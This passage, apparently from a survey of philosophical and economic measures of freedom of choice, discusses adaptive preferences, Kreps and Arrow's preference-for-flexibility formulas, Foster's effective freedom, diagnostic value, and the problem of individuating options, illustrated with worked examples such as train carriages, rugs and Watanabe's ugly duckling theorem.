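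Costella objects that this requires too much information. Bob would have to know what his deeper values are and how each one ranks the careers, and an outside observer would have to learn this from him. This is a problem for any practical index, though it doesn't show that the idea is wrong. Binder's method also assumes that adapting changes Bob's overall preference but not his deeper values. If the ban lasts long enough for him to stop caring about treating the sick, all his values may favour farming, and the two menus tie again.

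### Choice as self-expression

Costella's own reply keeps Bob's actual preferences but uses them for a different purpose. It starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that people value choice partly because their choices express who they are. Choosing a career, a present or the colour of a curtain can do this, but only if the person could have chosen something else. An unchosen option therefore has value when rejecting it lets the person express something. This helps answer which rejected options matter, a question that Sen's example of fasting left open.

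Costella gives three conditions. An option adds to the self-expressive value of a menu if and only if

- the person can compare it, all things considered, with the best option on the menu;
- she is not indifferent between the two;
- it is not "dominatedly worse" than the best option, which means that at least one of her cares and concerns does not rank it lower.

The second condition excludes options that a person would happily choose between by tossing a coin. Costella imagines an Italian scholar who prefers espresso as an Italian and americano as a scholar, but is indifferent overall. Choosing the espresso expresses nothing, because she would have been just as willing to take the americano. The third condition excludes being beaten to death as an alternative to a fulfilling life. None of Bob's concerns favours the beating, so rejecting it expresses nothing beyond what he already expresses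 by choosing the life.

The hardest case for the third condition is Chris, who ranks steak below noodles with tofu for reasons of sustainability, animal welfare and taste. Turning down the steak still seems to express something. Costella answers that this is only because other people eat meat and Chris wants to stand apart from them. This answer is plausible, but it makes the value of Chris's menu depend on other people's tastes.

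The conditions give the desired result for Bob. After he adapts, he can still compare medicine with farming and is not indifferent between them. Medicine is also not dominatedly worse, because adapting leaves his separate concerns unchanged. Costella supports this last claim by reviewing several accounts of adaptive preferences. Ben Colburn and Heinz Welsch, for instance, hold that a person who adapts changes how much weight he gives his concerns, so the concern that favoured medicine still does. Both careers are therefore essential, and C₁ beats C₂ by 2 to 1 before and after Bob adapts.

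Jon Elster's account fits less well, because he holds that a person who has adapted would still choose the lost option if it became available again. Costella defines a preference partly as a disposition to choose one option over another when both are available. On her definition, Elster's Bob never stopped preferring medicine, so there is no adaptation for the ranking to withstand.

Costella argues that her method needs much less information than Binder's. For ten options, Binder's method requires knowing how a person's values rank all 45 pairs, while Costella's requires only the nine pairs that include the best option. For each of those nine, someone still has to find out whether any of the person's concerns favours the lesser option. Costella says this is unnecessary for adaptive preferences, because the accounts she discusses guarantee the answer. An official could rely on that guarantee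 only if they knew that Bob's preference was adaptive, and would otherwise have to ask about his concerns.

The reply doesn't cover the case where Bob adapts only halfway and becomes indifferent between being a doctor and being a farmer. By the second condition, medicine then adds no self-expressive value to his menu, so the ban takes none away. He would have lost some if he had turned against medicine. Costella's definition excludes the indifferent Bob because it requires him to strictly prefer farming. But he too has escaped a loss of freedom by wanting less, so the original objection also applies to him.

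Counting self-expressive options also brings back some problems of simple counting. If engineering, teaching and nursing each appeal to at least one of Jill's concerns, {teacher, nurse} beats {engineer} by 2 to 1, although engineering is her favourite. Near-duplicates also count separately, because Costella compares each option only with the best one. If Jill wants to be an engineer and some concern of hers favours clerking, two almost identical clerking jobs add twice as much as one. Costella does not claim that freedom consists only of self-expression, and a ranking could combine it with other considerations. It would then need a weight for each, as do the rules that combine quality and number.

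Costella accepts that her reply fails when oppression shapes a person's concerns. Her example is a woman in a conservative society who judges a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every respect that matters to her. The miniskirt then adds nothing to the self-expressive value of her wardrobe, although its availability may well add to her freedom. Costella treats this as a separate problem, which she calls higher-order adaptation, because unlike Bob's adaptation it changes a person's concerns.

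The contented slave may be a similar case to the woman in the long dress. If he has only given more weight to safety than to independence, one of his concerns still favours leaving, and his inability to leave reduces his freedom under Costella's rule. But if a lifetime of slavery has left him with no concern that favours leaving, the rule assigns him as much freedom as a man who could leave, and an observer could not detect the difference from his preferences or concerns.

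## Judging a set by the preferences a person might have

Foster objected that rules combining the quality of options with their number don't explain why an option should matter to Jill when she is certain not to choose it. One answer is that she may not be certain. If she is still undecided between teaching and engineering, it is worth keeping both open even though she will turn one down, just as fire insurance is worth having even in a year without a fire.

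The argument depends on Jill first getting a menu when she knows only which preferences she might have, then learning which one she has and picking the best option by that preference. Economists reasoned this way about flexibility and "option value" long before anyone applied the idea to freedom. When Kenneth Arrow applied it, he drew on work going back to 1942.

### Adding up the best options

Foster's example is Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some nights she likes dance scenes and dislikes fights, so she values a film at its number of dances minus its number of fights. On other nights her tastes are reversed, and she values it at its fights minus its dances. Suppose there are four films: a musical with five more dances than fights, a romance with two more, a drama with equal numbers, and a thriller with three more fights than dances. Her two preferences rank them in opposite orders.

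Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how someone in Kamala's position would rank menus. He imposed two conditions on a complete and transitive ranking:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding some options to a menu makes it no better, adding them still makes it no better once the menu has gained other options too.

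Kreps proved that a ranking of finite menus meets both conditions if and only if one can find a list of states, and a value u(x, s) for each option x in each state s, such that the ranking follows the score

V(A) = the sum, over every state s, of the highest u(x, s) among the options x in A.

Each state stands for a preference the person might have. Kreps began with her ranking of menus and showed that it looks as if she had several possible preferences, without assuming that she does.

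Kreps dropped the best-option rule's stricter requirement that combining two menus gives a menu exactly as good as the better of the two. Kamala's ranking violates it, because she prefers a cinema showing both the musical and the thriller to a cinema showing only one of them.

Arrow's version, from 1995, adds the probability p(s) that each preference will turn out to be hers:

U(A) = the sum, over every s, of p(s) × the highest u(x, s) among the options x in A.

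The table applies both formulas to Kamala, with dance nights and fight nights equally likely.

| Films showing | Best on a dance night | Best on a fight night | Kreps's sum | Arrow's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Drama | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thriller | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Romance, drama | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Musical, drama | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Drama, thriller | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
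| Musical, thriller | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Musical, drama, thriller | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

The drama adds nothing when the musical and the thriller are both showing, since Kamala would never pick it. It adds 2.5 to the musical alone but only 1.5 to the thriller alone, although each of those menus scores 0. Arrow's measure therefore violates one-way independence, which Foster lists among the intuitive properties it loses. But someone who worries about near-duplicates should welcome the violation. The drama adds less to the thriller because, by Kamala's own standards, it is more like the thriller than like the musical. Van Hees wanted a new option to add less when it resembles an existing one, and had trouble getting this result from distances alone.

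Arrow's measure ranks every pair of menus, which he thought a usable concept of freedom had to do, but the ranking depends on how the analyst scales the values. Suppose fights matter three times as much to Kamala on a fight night as dances do on a dance night. The drama and the thriller together then score 4.5, ahead of the musical and the drama at 2.5, although she still ranks the films in the same order on each kind of night. The menus would rank the same way if her values were as in the table but fight nights were three times as common as dance nights. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, makes the general point that models in Kreps's tradition cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which tastes she will have. He tries to separate them by observing how her choice of menu varies with the information she receives.

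### Requiring every possible preference to agree

Foster's own rule, which he calls effective freedom, needs neither probabilities nor scales:

Set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B (A ≽ B) exactly when the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B under every preference the person might have.

Kamala's two preferences rank every pair of films in opposite orders, so the rule leaves all one-film menus unranked. But it ranks the menu of the musical and the thriller above the menu of the romance and the drama, because under both preferences the first menu contains the best film.

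The more preferences a person might have, the fewer pairs of menus the rule can rank. If she can have only one preference, it is the best-option rule. If she can have any preference, it reduces to inclusion, which left nine pairs of Jill's menus unranked. If Jill might prefer either engineering or teaching to the other but would always put nursing last, only four pairs are unranked. Each of these compares a menu that has engineering but not teaching with one that has teaching but not engineering.

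Foster closes such gaps by counting the options that are "effectively" on each menu, as he did for the best-option rule. With several possible preferences, these are the options that are no better than the menu's best option under any preference Jill might have. {engineer} scores 2 because it effectively includes nursing but not teaching, and {teacher} also scores 2. {engineer, teacher} scores 3, and adding nursing leaves it at 3. If Jill has only one possible preference, this score ranks menus as the best-option rule does, and if she could have any preference, it ranks them as the counting rule does.

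The rule also handles Sen's menus of wonderful and dismal options well. Suppose every possible preference ranks all the good options above all the dismal ones, but the preferences differ within each group. The good menu then gives more freedom than the bad one, and adding more dismal options does not change this. Having all three good options still gives more freedom than having one. The rules that combined quality with number needed a separate assumption for each of these results, but here they follow from the preferences the person might have.

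One menu gives at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when it scores at least as high on Arrow's measure under every set of probabilities the analyst might use. An analyst who distrusts the probabilities can therefore keep only the comparisons that Foster's rule gives.

### When the person finds out what she wants

All three rules assume that the person learns her preference before she picks an option. In 2002, Sen proposed a stricter rule that suits someone who has to pick first. On his rule, A gives at least as much freedom as B only if a single option on A is at least as good as everything on B under every possible preference. The rule can't rank the musical and the thriller against the romance and the drama, because neither pair has a film that is at least as good as both films in the other pair on both kinds of night.

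Timing also affects which options are worth having. If Kamala books a week ahead, she won't know what mood she'll be in. If she is cautious, she will compare each film's worst outcome. At worst, the musical is worth −5, the thriller −3 and the drama 0, so she would book the drama, even though it added nothing when she knew her mood.

A person often has to try something, rather than wait, to learn what she wants. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, calls the worth of options that teach people about their preferences "diagnostic value". His example is Elizabeth, who can buy a cheap ticket for either an opera or a ballet. She knows she likes opera but has never seen a ballet. She goes to the ballet and dislikes it intensely. The evening was worse than the opera would have been, but what she learned will help her choose in future.

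An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from Kreps's model. Suppose an evening at the opera is worth 6 to Elizabeth, and an evening at the ballet is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0.

- If she must choose for a single evening without knowing, the ballet is worth 5 on average. She picks the opera, and having the ballet on the menu adds nothing.
- If someone could tell her beforehand whether she likes ballet, as in Kreps's model, the menu would be worth (10 + 6)/2 = 8 an evening, or 80 over ten evenings.
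- If she can find out only by going, she can try the ballet on the first of ten evenings and then stay with whichever she prefers. This is worth (100 + 54)/2 = 77 on average, while ten operas are worth 60.

The ballet is therefore worth having as an option even though it is never the best bet for one evening. A ranking based on Elizabeth's current preferences would give it no value, and Kreps's formula would give it slightly too much, because the formula leaves out the loss from a disappointing evening.

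Cote thinks that knowing one's own tastes and judging well are part of living well, not only a means to better evenings later. He also restricts what counts as learning. A drunk man who develops a desire to ride a shopping trolley off a roof has learned nothing that would justify it. Someone who loses interest in a competition on hearing that she is unlikely to win has learned something, but it gives her no reason to value winning less. By this standard, when a person stops wanting an option because it is unavailable, that does not show that she has discovered what she really wants. Without some such standard, any upheaval in a person's tastes would count in favour of the options that caused it. But applying the standard requires judging which changes of mind are reasonable responses to experience, and observers may disagree about that.

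These models also assume that the person picks the best option once she knows her preference. Cote describes a measure by the philosopher Peter Vallentyne that instead uses the choices she is likely to make. Alice is equally likely to stay in, which is worth 2 to her, or go for a walk, which is worth 5 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. With an even chance of rain, her menu is worth 2.25 on average. If she could not stay in, it would be worth 2.5, so taking away an option helps her. Kreps's first condition rules this out. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends his theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves to a smaller menu. Such people may be sensible, but a measure that follows their wishes plainly measures how well they will do rather than how free they are.

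### Counting as a special case

The counting rule is a special case of Kreps's formula. Suppose there is one state for each option in X, in which that option is worth 1 and every other option is worth 0. A menu then scores 1 for each state whose option it contains, so its score is the number of options on it. In Arrow's version, with n equally likely states, menu A scores |A|/n, the chance that it contains the one option the person wants. Gustafsson's expected compromise has the same form. Each option in X again has its own state, but the other options' values in that state fall with their distance from that state's own option. If all options are equally far apart, his measure also ranks menus by counting.

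A less extreme assumption also leads to counting. Suppose the values of the options are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all k options on a menu are worth less than t is then tᵏ, so the best of them is worth k/(k + 1) on average. That is 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Larger menus rank higher, but each further option adds less than the last. The earlier average over every order of Jill's three jobs gave these same fractions, multiplied by 4.

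The result depends on the values being independent. If a red bus and a blue bus always have the same value to the traveller, the two together are worth only 1/2, and a train and both buses are worth 2/3, the same as a train and one bus. If the buses have the same value nine times in ten and independent values otherwise, they are worth about 0.52 together. The more often two options have the same value, the less the second one adds, so the formula requires no separate measure of their similarity. It does require an estimate of how often a person who wants one bus would want the other just as much.

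In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) connect counting with random preferences in a different setting. A mechanism, such as an election or a scheme for allocating school places, is a rule that turns people's reported preferences into an outcome. Basteck and Lojkine study mechanisms in which nobody can gain by misreporting. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could bring about by changing her report while everyone else's stays the same. If three graduates choose in turn from three jobs, the first has a menu of three, the second two and the third one. In a vote between two outcomes, a voter has a menu of two if her vote decides the result and a menu of one otherwise.

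If a graduate's preferences are drawn at random, with every strict order of the jobs equally likely, her chances of getting each job are as follows.

| Options on her menu | Gets her favourite | Gets her second choice | Gets her last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A longer menu gives a person at least as good a chance of getting her favourite outcome and of avoiding her last choice. Basteck and Lojkine prove that, for any number of outcomes, one person has at least as many options as another if and only if, for every rank, she is at least as likely to get an outcome of that rank or better. If everyone's preferences are random and a person's are independent of the others', the average size of her menu equals the number of possible outcomes multiplied by her chance of getting her favourite.

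Basteck and Lojkine also try to remove duplicates from the count. Two outcomes count as one for Jill if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she could have. This replaces Pattanaik and Xu's similarity relation with information about preferences, so nobody has to supply a list of similar pairs. The remedy is weak, as Basteck and Lojkine partly concede. Two identical clerking jobs with different payroll numbers would merge, but a red car and a blue one stay separate if she cares about the colour under even one possible preference.

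If each outcome is the unique favourite under some possible preference, then one mechanism never leaves a person worse off than another if and only if her menu under the first always contains her menu under the second. Without that assumption, the result fails. Suppose Jill would rank clerking last under every preference she might have. She is then always better off with a menu of engineering and teaching than with a menu of clerking alone, although neither menu contains the other. Foster's rule can rank these two menus because it takes into account that she will never want to be a clerk.

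### Whether counting presupposes preferences

Foster concludes from the link with Arrow's measure that the counting rule rests on "unrealistic assumptions". The rule treats a person as equally likely to prefer each option, but hardly anyone is as likely to want to be a porter as a teacher. The result also depends on how the options are listed. If a traveller is equally likely to want a train, a red bus or a blue bus, the chance that she wants a bus is 2/3, but if the list has only one bus the chance is 1/2, even though the number of bus colours doesn't affect whether she wants to travel by bus.

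The fact that counting fits Kreps's formula doesn't show that someone who counts is making these assumptions. Suppose menus are ranked by the total number of letters in the names of the jobs, so that {engineer} scores 8 and {teacher, nurse} scores 12. This ranking also fits the formula, with one state for each job, in which that job is worth its number of letters and the others are worth nothing. Yet counting letters involves no view about what Jill might want. Every complete and transitive ranking on which each additional option makes a menu strictly better meets both of Kreps's conditions, because the second condition applies only when adding something makes no difference, which never happens on such a ranking. A ranking that fits the formula therefore behaves as if it came from possible preferences, but this is very weak evidence that it did.

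The states need not represent preferences. In Nehring and Puppe's attribute rule, each attribute can serve as a state in which the options that have it are worth its weight and the others are worth 0. States can also be converted into attributes. If three jobs are worth 5, 3 and 1 in some state, the attributes "worth at least 1", "worth at least 3" and "worth at least 5", with weights of 1, 2 and 2, give every menu the same score as that state does. So the same arithmetic can describe what the options are like or what someone might want from them.

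The counting rule also doesn't pick out a single set of possible preferences. It follows both from assuming that the traveller wants exactly one thing and from assuming that values are spread evenly, which are very different beliefs about her. An observer needs more than a ranking of menus to tell them apart. Dekel and colleagues use a richer set of things for people to choose between, which gives them uniqueness results that Kreps's model could not give. *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (Nehring, 1999) has people choose between gambles whose prizes are menus, and shows that ranking these gambles by the expected value of the best option amounts to a preference for "more opportunities in expectation".

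Two assumptions about a person's preferences can rank menus the same way but rank gambles over those menus differently. Suppose a traveller can have a menu of two options for certain, or toss a coin and get three options on heads and one on tails. If she wants exactly one thing and every option is equally likely to be it, the gamble and the certain menu are equally good. If instead the options' values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gamble is worth (3/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.625 on average, which is less than the 2/3 she can expect from the certain menu. The counting rule does not rank gambles, so it is compatible with either answer.

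Foster's criticism therefore applies to the defence of counting that appeals to missing information, because that defence relies on a belief about Jill's wishes that is usually false. Someone who defends counting on the ground that choice is valuable in itself can treat the match with random preferences as a coincidence. But she then needs another reason to count each item on the list as exactly one unit of choice, since she cannot appeal to the chance that Jill will want it.

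### Reasonable preferences

Rules based on possible preferences require someone to decide which preferences count as possible. If every conceivable preference counts, then even the option of being beaten to death adds to a person's freedom, because someone could conceivably choose it. Jones and Sugden (1982), Pattanaik and Xu (1998) and Sugden (1998) proposed using only the preferences that a person could reasonably have. Under a simple rule of this kind, an option counts only if some reasonable preference would rank it first on the menu. Teaching then adds to Jill's freedom even if she doesn't want to teach, because a reasonable person in her position might, but the option of being beaten to death adds nothing.

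The rule doesn't remove near-duplicates, because someone who reasonably likes clerking best could put either of two almost identical clerking jobs first. The greater difficulty is deciding what "reasonable" means. Costella distinguishes several answers. A preference might be reasonable by some objective standard, or because the person could come to hold it, or because people in her social group hold it, or because a large enough share of society does. These answers can conflict in exactly the cases that a measure of freedom ought to get right. In Foster's story, Jill's society closes engineering to her as unsuitable for women. If hardly any women around her want to be engineers, then by the standard of her social group, closing it doesn't reduce her freedom. An objective standard would count the loss, but somebody has to write that standard and defend it to people who disagree.

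Van Hees and Wissenburg (1999), in *Freedom and Opportunity*, object to the whole approach. They consider measures based on fixed preferences, on possible future preferences and on the preferences of reasonable people, and argue that each leaves important conceptual problems unsolved. In their view, the measures differ in their moral standards for the quality of options, not in their conceptions of freedom. The objection is strongest against reasonable preferences. Two people could agree on every fact about Jill, her jobs and her society, and still rank her menus differently because they disagree about whether anyone could reasonably want to be a hermit. Deciding which preferences are reasonable therefore requires the value judgement that the counting rule was meant to avoid.

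Using possible future preferences doesn't avoid this problem. What Jill might come to want is a matter of fact, however hard it is to discover, but the facts don't determine which possibilities to include. Suppose she is equally likely to want to be an engineer or a teacher, and the job she wants is worth 1 and the other 0. Closing engineering to her then lowers Arrow's measure of her menu from 1 to 0.5. If a government campaign first cuts the chance that she will want to be an engineer to one in ten, the same closure lowers the measure only from 1 to 0.9. This is the problem of adaptive preferences again, with probabilities in place of a settled preference. An analyst can avoid it by using the chances as they stood before the campaign, but would presumably not do the same if a good science teacher had changed Jill's chances just as much. Treating the two cases differently requires a view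 about which influences on a person are legitimate.

Van Hees and Wissenburg propose discussing the meaning of freedom separately from the value of sets of options. Cote similarly holds that the quality of a person's options affects how valuable her freedom is but not how much of it she has. If they are right, the formulas of Kreps and Arrow are good tools for working out what a menu is worth to someone who doesn't yet know what she will want, and the value judgements they require are not a flaw, because the formulas measure worth. The amount of freedom would then need its own measure, which could not rely on people's possible preferences to decide whether a red car and a blue one are two options or one.

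## Whether a list of options can be drawn up without value judgements

Even measures that leave preferences out need a list of options, and someone has to decide whether a red car and a blue one count as two options or one. Pattanaik and Xu's axioms cover how to compare menus drawn from a set of options X, but not what belongs in X. Sugden (2003), in *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, argues that nobody can draw up such a list neutrally, because any way of dividing up options is either arbitrary or rests on assumptions about what people might normally or reasonably want to choose. If he is right, judgements about what matters come in before anyone applies a measure.

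### One train or two

Suppose Ann can travel by train or bus, while Ben can walk, cycle or drive. Under the counting rule, Ben has more freedom because he has three options and Ann has two. But Ann can sit in the front or rear carriage of the train, and on the upper or lower deck of the bus. If these count separately, she has four options and Ben still has three.

Both lists fit the definition of a menu, because nobody can sit in two carriages at once. The counting axioms can also be applied to either list, but the results conflict. If the bus stops running, the short list becomes {train}, which gives Ann no more freedom than someone who can only walk, while the long list becomes {front carriage, rear carriage}, which gives her more.

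Some divisions are plainly mistakes because they count the same act twice. In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Garnett (2016) thinks the freedom to savour a Chianti's bouquet adds nothing to the freedom to drink the Chianti, because it is only another description of the same act. In the same way, "take the train" and "go by rail" are one option. Avoiding double counting doesn't help with Ann's carriages, because sitting in the front is a different act from sitting in the rear.

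Splitting an option into m versions adds m − 1 to the count of every menu that includes it. If neither of two menus contains the other, each has an option the other lacks, so an analyst can put either menu ahead by splitting an option found only in that menu finely enough. If one menu contains the other, the larger one stays ahead, because splitting a shared option adds the same number to both. The only comparisons that hold however the options are split are therefore those in which one menu contains the other. Klemisch-Ahlert's weighted rankings had the same property, because splitting an option into five versions has the same effect on a count as giving it a weight of five.

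This undermines the idea that equal weights are the neutral choice. It also affects the defence of counting that appeals to missing information, because an official who knows only how many occupations are open in a district is relying on how the register's compiler divided them, including whether the compiler listed nurses and children's nurses separately.

Philosophers of action have met a similar difficulty. *Counting Actions* (1980), a doctoral dissertation, argues that circumstances, rather than the concept of an action, determine whether someone has done one thing or two. Maher's *Action Individuation* argues that actions differ by their normative features, such as what licenses them and what they license. On that view, the two carriages might count once if the same ticket covers both, while a first-class carriage would count separately. Both works are about things people do rather than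 things they could do, but if the concept of an action doesn't fix how many things Ann did this morning, it is hard to see how it could fix how many she might have done.

### Choosing a scale

Counting can't rank infinite menus, so economists measure their length or volume instead. Suppose a weaver makes square rugs to order. One customer can have any rug with a side of up to 1 metre, and another can have any rug with a side from 1 to 1.9 metres. The ranges have lengths of 1 and 0.9, so the first customer has more freedom by this measure. If the rugs are listed by area instead, the ranges become 0 to 1 and 1 to 3.61 square metres, with lengths of 1 and 2.61. The second customer now has far more freedom, even though both customers can choose from the same rugs as before.

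Pattanaik and Xu's *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments* (2000) considers menus made up of bundles of goods. Ranking such menus by volume avoids mild versions of this problem. Measuring flour in pounds instead of kilograms multiplies every volume by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Describing bundles of flour and oil by the starch and fat they contain has the same effect, because the amount of each nutrient is a fixed weighted sum of the amounts of flour and oil. With a single good and ranges that all start at zero, no change of scale can alter the ranking, since the longer range always contains the shorter.

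With two goods, a nonlinear change of scale can also reverse which menu counts as larger. Suppose one shopper can have a square rug with sides of up to 2 metres and up to 1 litre of paint, and another can have a square rug with sides of up to 1 metre and up to 2.1 litres of paint. If rugs are listed by side length, multiplying the two limits gives the menus volumes of 2 and 2.1, so the second shopper's menu is larger. If rugs are listed by area, the volumes are 4 and 2.1, so the first shopper's menu is larger.

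A customer buying wool by weight will compare areas, and one with a narrow hall will compare widths. With pitch, one of the two scales comes from physics. Suppose one singer can reach every note from 80 to 320 vibrations per second, and another every note from 400 to 800. The second singer's range is wider in vibrations, by 400 to 240. But each doubling is an octave, so the first singer has two octaves and the second has one, and musicians would say the first has more notes to choose from.

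In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) asks whether pitches are more alike the fewer vibrations separate them, or whether middle C is more like the C an octave above than like the D beside it. Psychologists can use laboratory comparisons to build a standard map of how alike pitches sound. Goodman accepts such a map as a measure of similarity under laboratory conditions, but he thinks the experiments create the measure rather than discover it.

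### The ugly duckling

The same difficulty arises more directly for measures that count only options that differ, because using them requires deciding which differences matter. A theorem of Satosi Watanabe shows that counting all the properties two options share does not avoid this decision.

Suppose every non-empty collection drawn from n objects defines a property, that of belonging to the collection. There are then 2ⁿ − 1 properties, and any two objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be either in or out of a collection that contains both. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, since it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans.

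Among a blue train, a red train, a blue bus and a red bus, any two vehicles share four properties. The table lists the shared properties for two of the pairs.

| Shared by the blue train and the red train | Shared by the blue train and the red bus |
|---|---|
| Is a train | Is a blue train or a red bus |
| Is not a blue bus | Is not a blue bus |
| Is not a red bus | Is not a red train |
| Is one of the four vehicles | Is one of the four vehicles |

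Logic alone gives no reason to accept "is a train" as a proper property and reject "is a blue train or a red bus". If a vehicle is called "matched" when it is a blue train or a red bus, then someone who starts with the words "blue" and "matched" can define a train as a vehicle that is either blue and matched or red and unmatched. In that person's vocabulary, "train" is the contrived term.

Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* examines whether a shorter list of properties would make some pairs of objects resemble each other more than others. For illustration, he measures resemblance as the number of properties two objects share divided by the number that either has. With every property included, any two vehicles score 4/(4 + 4 + 4) = 1/3. Dropping properties that nothing has leaves the score at 1/3. Keeping only the most specific properties makes it 0 for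 every pair, because two different objects never share one. David Armstrong's theory admits properties joined by "and" but rejects those formed with "or" or "not", and Blumson argues that it also gives 0 for every pair. A list taken from fundamental physics would contain properties such as mass and charge, but these are not the respects in which one train resembles another.

Blumson's own solution is to weight properties by how natural or important they are. Goodman had also considered importance, but thought it changed too quickly with context to support a fixed measure. At an airport check-in desk, he says, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about its owner and destination. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them, and when. Similarity is still useful, since people can say which respect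 they have in mind, but a measure of freedom that relies on it needs somebody to specify the respects and their weights. Nehring and Puppe's attribute rule requires this explicitly.

The theorem also gives the counting rule some unexpected support. Suppose an analyst uses the attribute rule, treats every collection of options as an attribute and gives each a weight of 1. A menu with k of the n options then scores 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For the four vehicles, menus of one, two, three and four options score 8, 12, 14 and 15. The score depends only on the number of options and rises with it, so the ranking is the same as the counting rule's. An analyst who refuses to say that any difference matters more than another will therefore rank menus as the counting rule does. But her ranking still depends on how she lists the options. If she lists each carriage of the blue train separately, she treats the carriages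 as being as different from each other as a train is from a bus.

### Ways to avoid the choice

Carter's grid of space and time gives definite answers in most of these cases. The front and rear carriages occupy different blocks, so they count separately. The sides of a square rug can grow only by whole blocks, so with blocks of one centimetre there are 100 sizes up to 1 metre and another 90 up to 1.9 metres. A difference in colour alone does not make two options count separately.

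Sugden's objection is that this is the perspective of physics, and that a biologist or an artist would measure changes to the world differently. An artist might well say that repainting a room changes it more than moving the furniture does. Carter (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview about his work, answers by separating three things that people ask of a measure:

- A value-free measure has no ethical terms in its definition.
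- A value-neutral measure doesn't imply that any one of a given set of ethical positions is better than the others. This comes in degrees, depending on how many positions the set includes.
- A value-independent measure is one that somebody can justify without appealing to ethics at all.

Carter claims only that a measure of overall freedom should be value-free. He accepts that there may be ethical reasons for choosing physical units, and thinks Sugden has shown at most that no measure is value-independent.

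Garnett doubts that this fully meets Sugden's point. He takes Sugden to mean that if people value freedom as room for originality, they need a measure that is neutral between all conceivable ways of living, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and that no measure can be. Garnett replies that anyone who values room for originality values something fairly definite, so the reasons for valuing it can help decide how to measure it. The remaining question is which measure is best. This reply counts against the claim that freedom is unmeasurable, but it also implies that someone has to choose the physical units for a reason, and that the reason comes from a view about why freedom matters.

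Another proposal is to describe options as finely as possible, so that nobody has to decide how much detail to include. If space and time are continuous, there is no finest description. If the analyst picks a very small unit instead, trivial variations dominate the count. Suppose a passenger can take only one train, and during the hour-long journey he has twenty moments when he can look left or right. He has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to spend the hour. Another passenger can choose among ten buses, which also take an hour but are so crowded that he has only ten such moments. He has 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 ways. By this count, the passenger with no choice of transport is about a hundred times as free. A defender of the method can accept this result, because the first passenger does have more movements open to him, but the count would be a poor guide for planning a bus service.

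A more promising approach drops the idea of a single correct list. Foster ranked two menus only when the order was the same under every preference the person might have, and one could similarly rank them only when the order is the same under every reasonable description of the options. Suppose a reasonable list may count the train as one option or two, and the bus as one or two, but must count any other way of travelling as one. Ann's score is then between 2 and 4, so she and Ben are unranked. But somebody with five other ways to travel has more freedom than Ann on every list. Likewise, a customer who can have any square rug from 1 to 2.5 metres wide has more freedom than one who can have any up to 1 metre wide, whether one measures the range of widths (1.5 against 1) or of areas (5.25 against 1).

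This lets people who disagree about carriages agree about many comparisons. They still have to settle which descriptions are reasonable, and the more they accept, the fewer pairs of sets they can rank. If they accept every way of splitting the options, they can rank two sets only when one includes the other.

Inclusion needs no weights, units or similarity judgements, which makes it the safest position for anyone who wants to avoid value judgements. But it leaves many pairs of menus unranked, and the share it can rank falls quickly as the number of options grows. With n options, inclusion ranks 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 pairs of different menus. That is 57 per cent of the pairs for Jill's three jobs, 39 per cent with five options, 11 per cent with ten and 0.6 per cent with twenty.

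Even ranking menus by inclusion requires judging that an option on one menu is the same as an option on another. Goodman says that whether two actions are instances of the same behaviour depends on how we interpret them. If someone swats a fly and hears "Do that again", she may need to ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the movement. Comparing two people raises this problem constantly, since Ann's commute by train is never exactly the same as her neighbour's. In Sen's x/S notation, no option appears on two menus, so inclusion can't rank one menu above another. The judgement is easiest when comparing one person's menus before and after a ban. If a government forbids her to worship and offers nothing in its place, her new menu is part of her old one on any ordinary list.

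### What kind of judgement a count needs

The claim that a count of options can't be value-free may mean that the count requires the chooser's own preferences, someone's judgement about which differences are relevant, or a full theory of what is good. The train, rug and ugly duckling arguments support only the claim about relevance.

None of the cases requires anyone to ask Ann what she likes. A transport planner will list the train once, because both carriages go to the same place, while a fire inspector counting the ways out will list the carriages separately. Each list is sensible for its purpose. Ann's preferences could also determine how to list the options, and Basteck and Lojkine use a person's possible preferences to merge duplicates, but this is only one way to do it.

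Relevance depends on what people in general care about. Lawrence Crocker, whom Garnett quotes, says that someone who can be a poet or a baseball pitcher is freer than someone who can be a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position. Garnett points out that if we sorted careers by their first letters, the poet and the pitcher would be the similar pair. Nobody sorts them that way, because the first letter of a job serves nobody's interests. Judging relevance by general interests is close to what Sugden said about assuming what people normally want, and it requires much less than knowing what a particular person wants.

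A full theory of the good would be a much stronger requirement, and Garnett gives a good example against it. One set offers a choice between contraceptives from two different packets, and another offers a choice between a contraceptive and an abortion. Two people who disagree bitterly about abortion can agree that the second set is more varied, yet disagree about which set is more valuable. They can therefore divide up the options in the same way even though they disagree about what is worth choosing.

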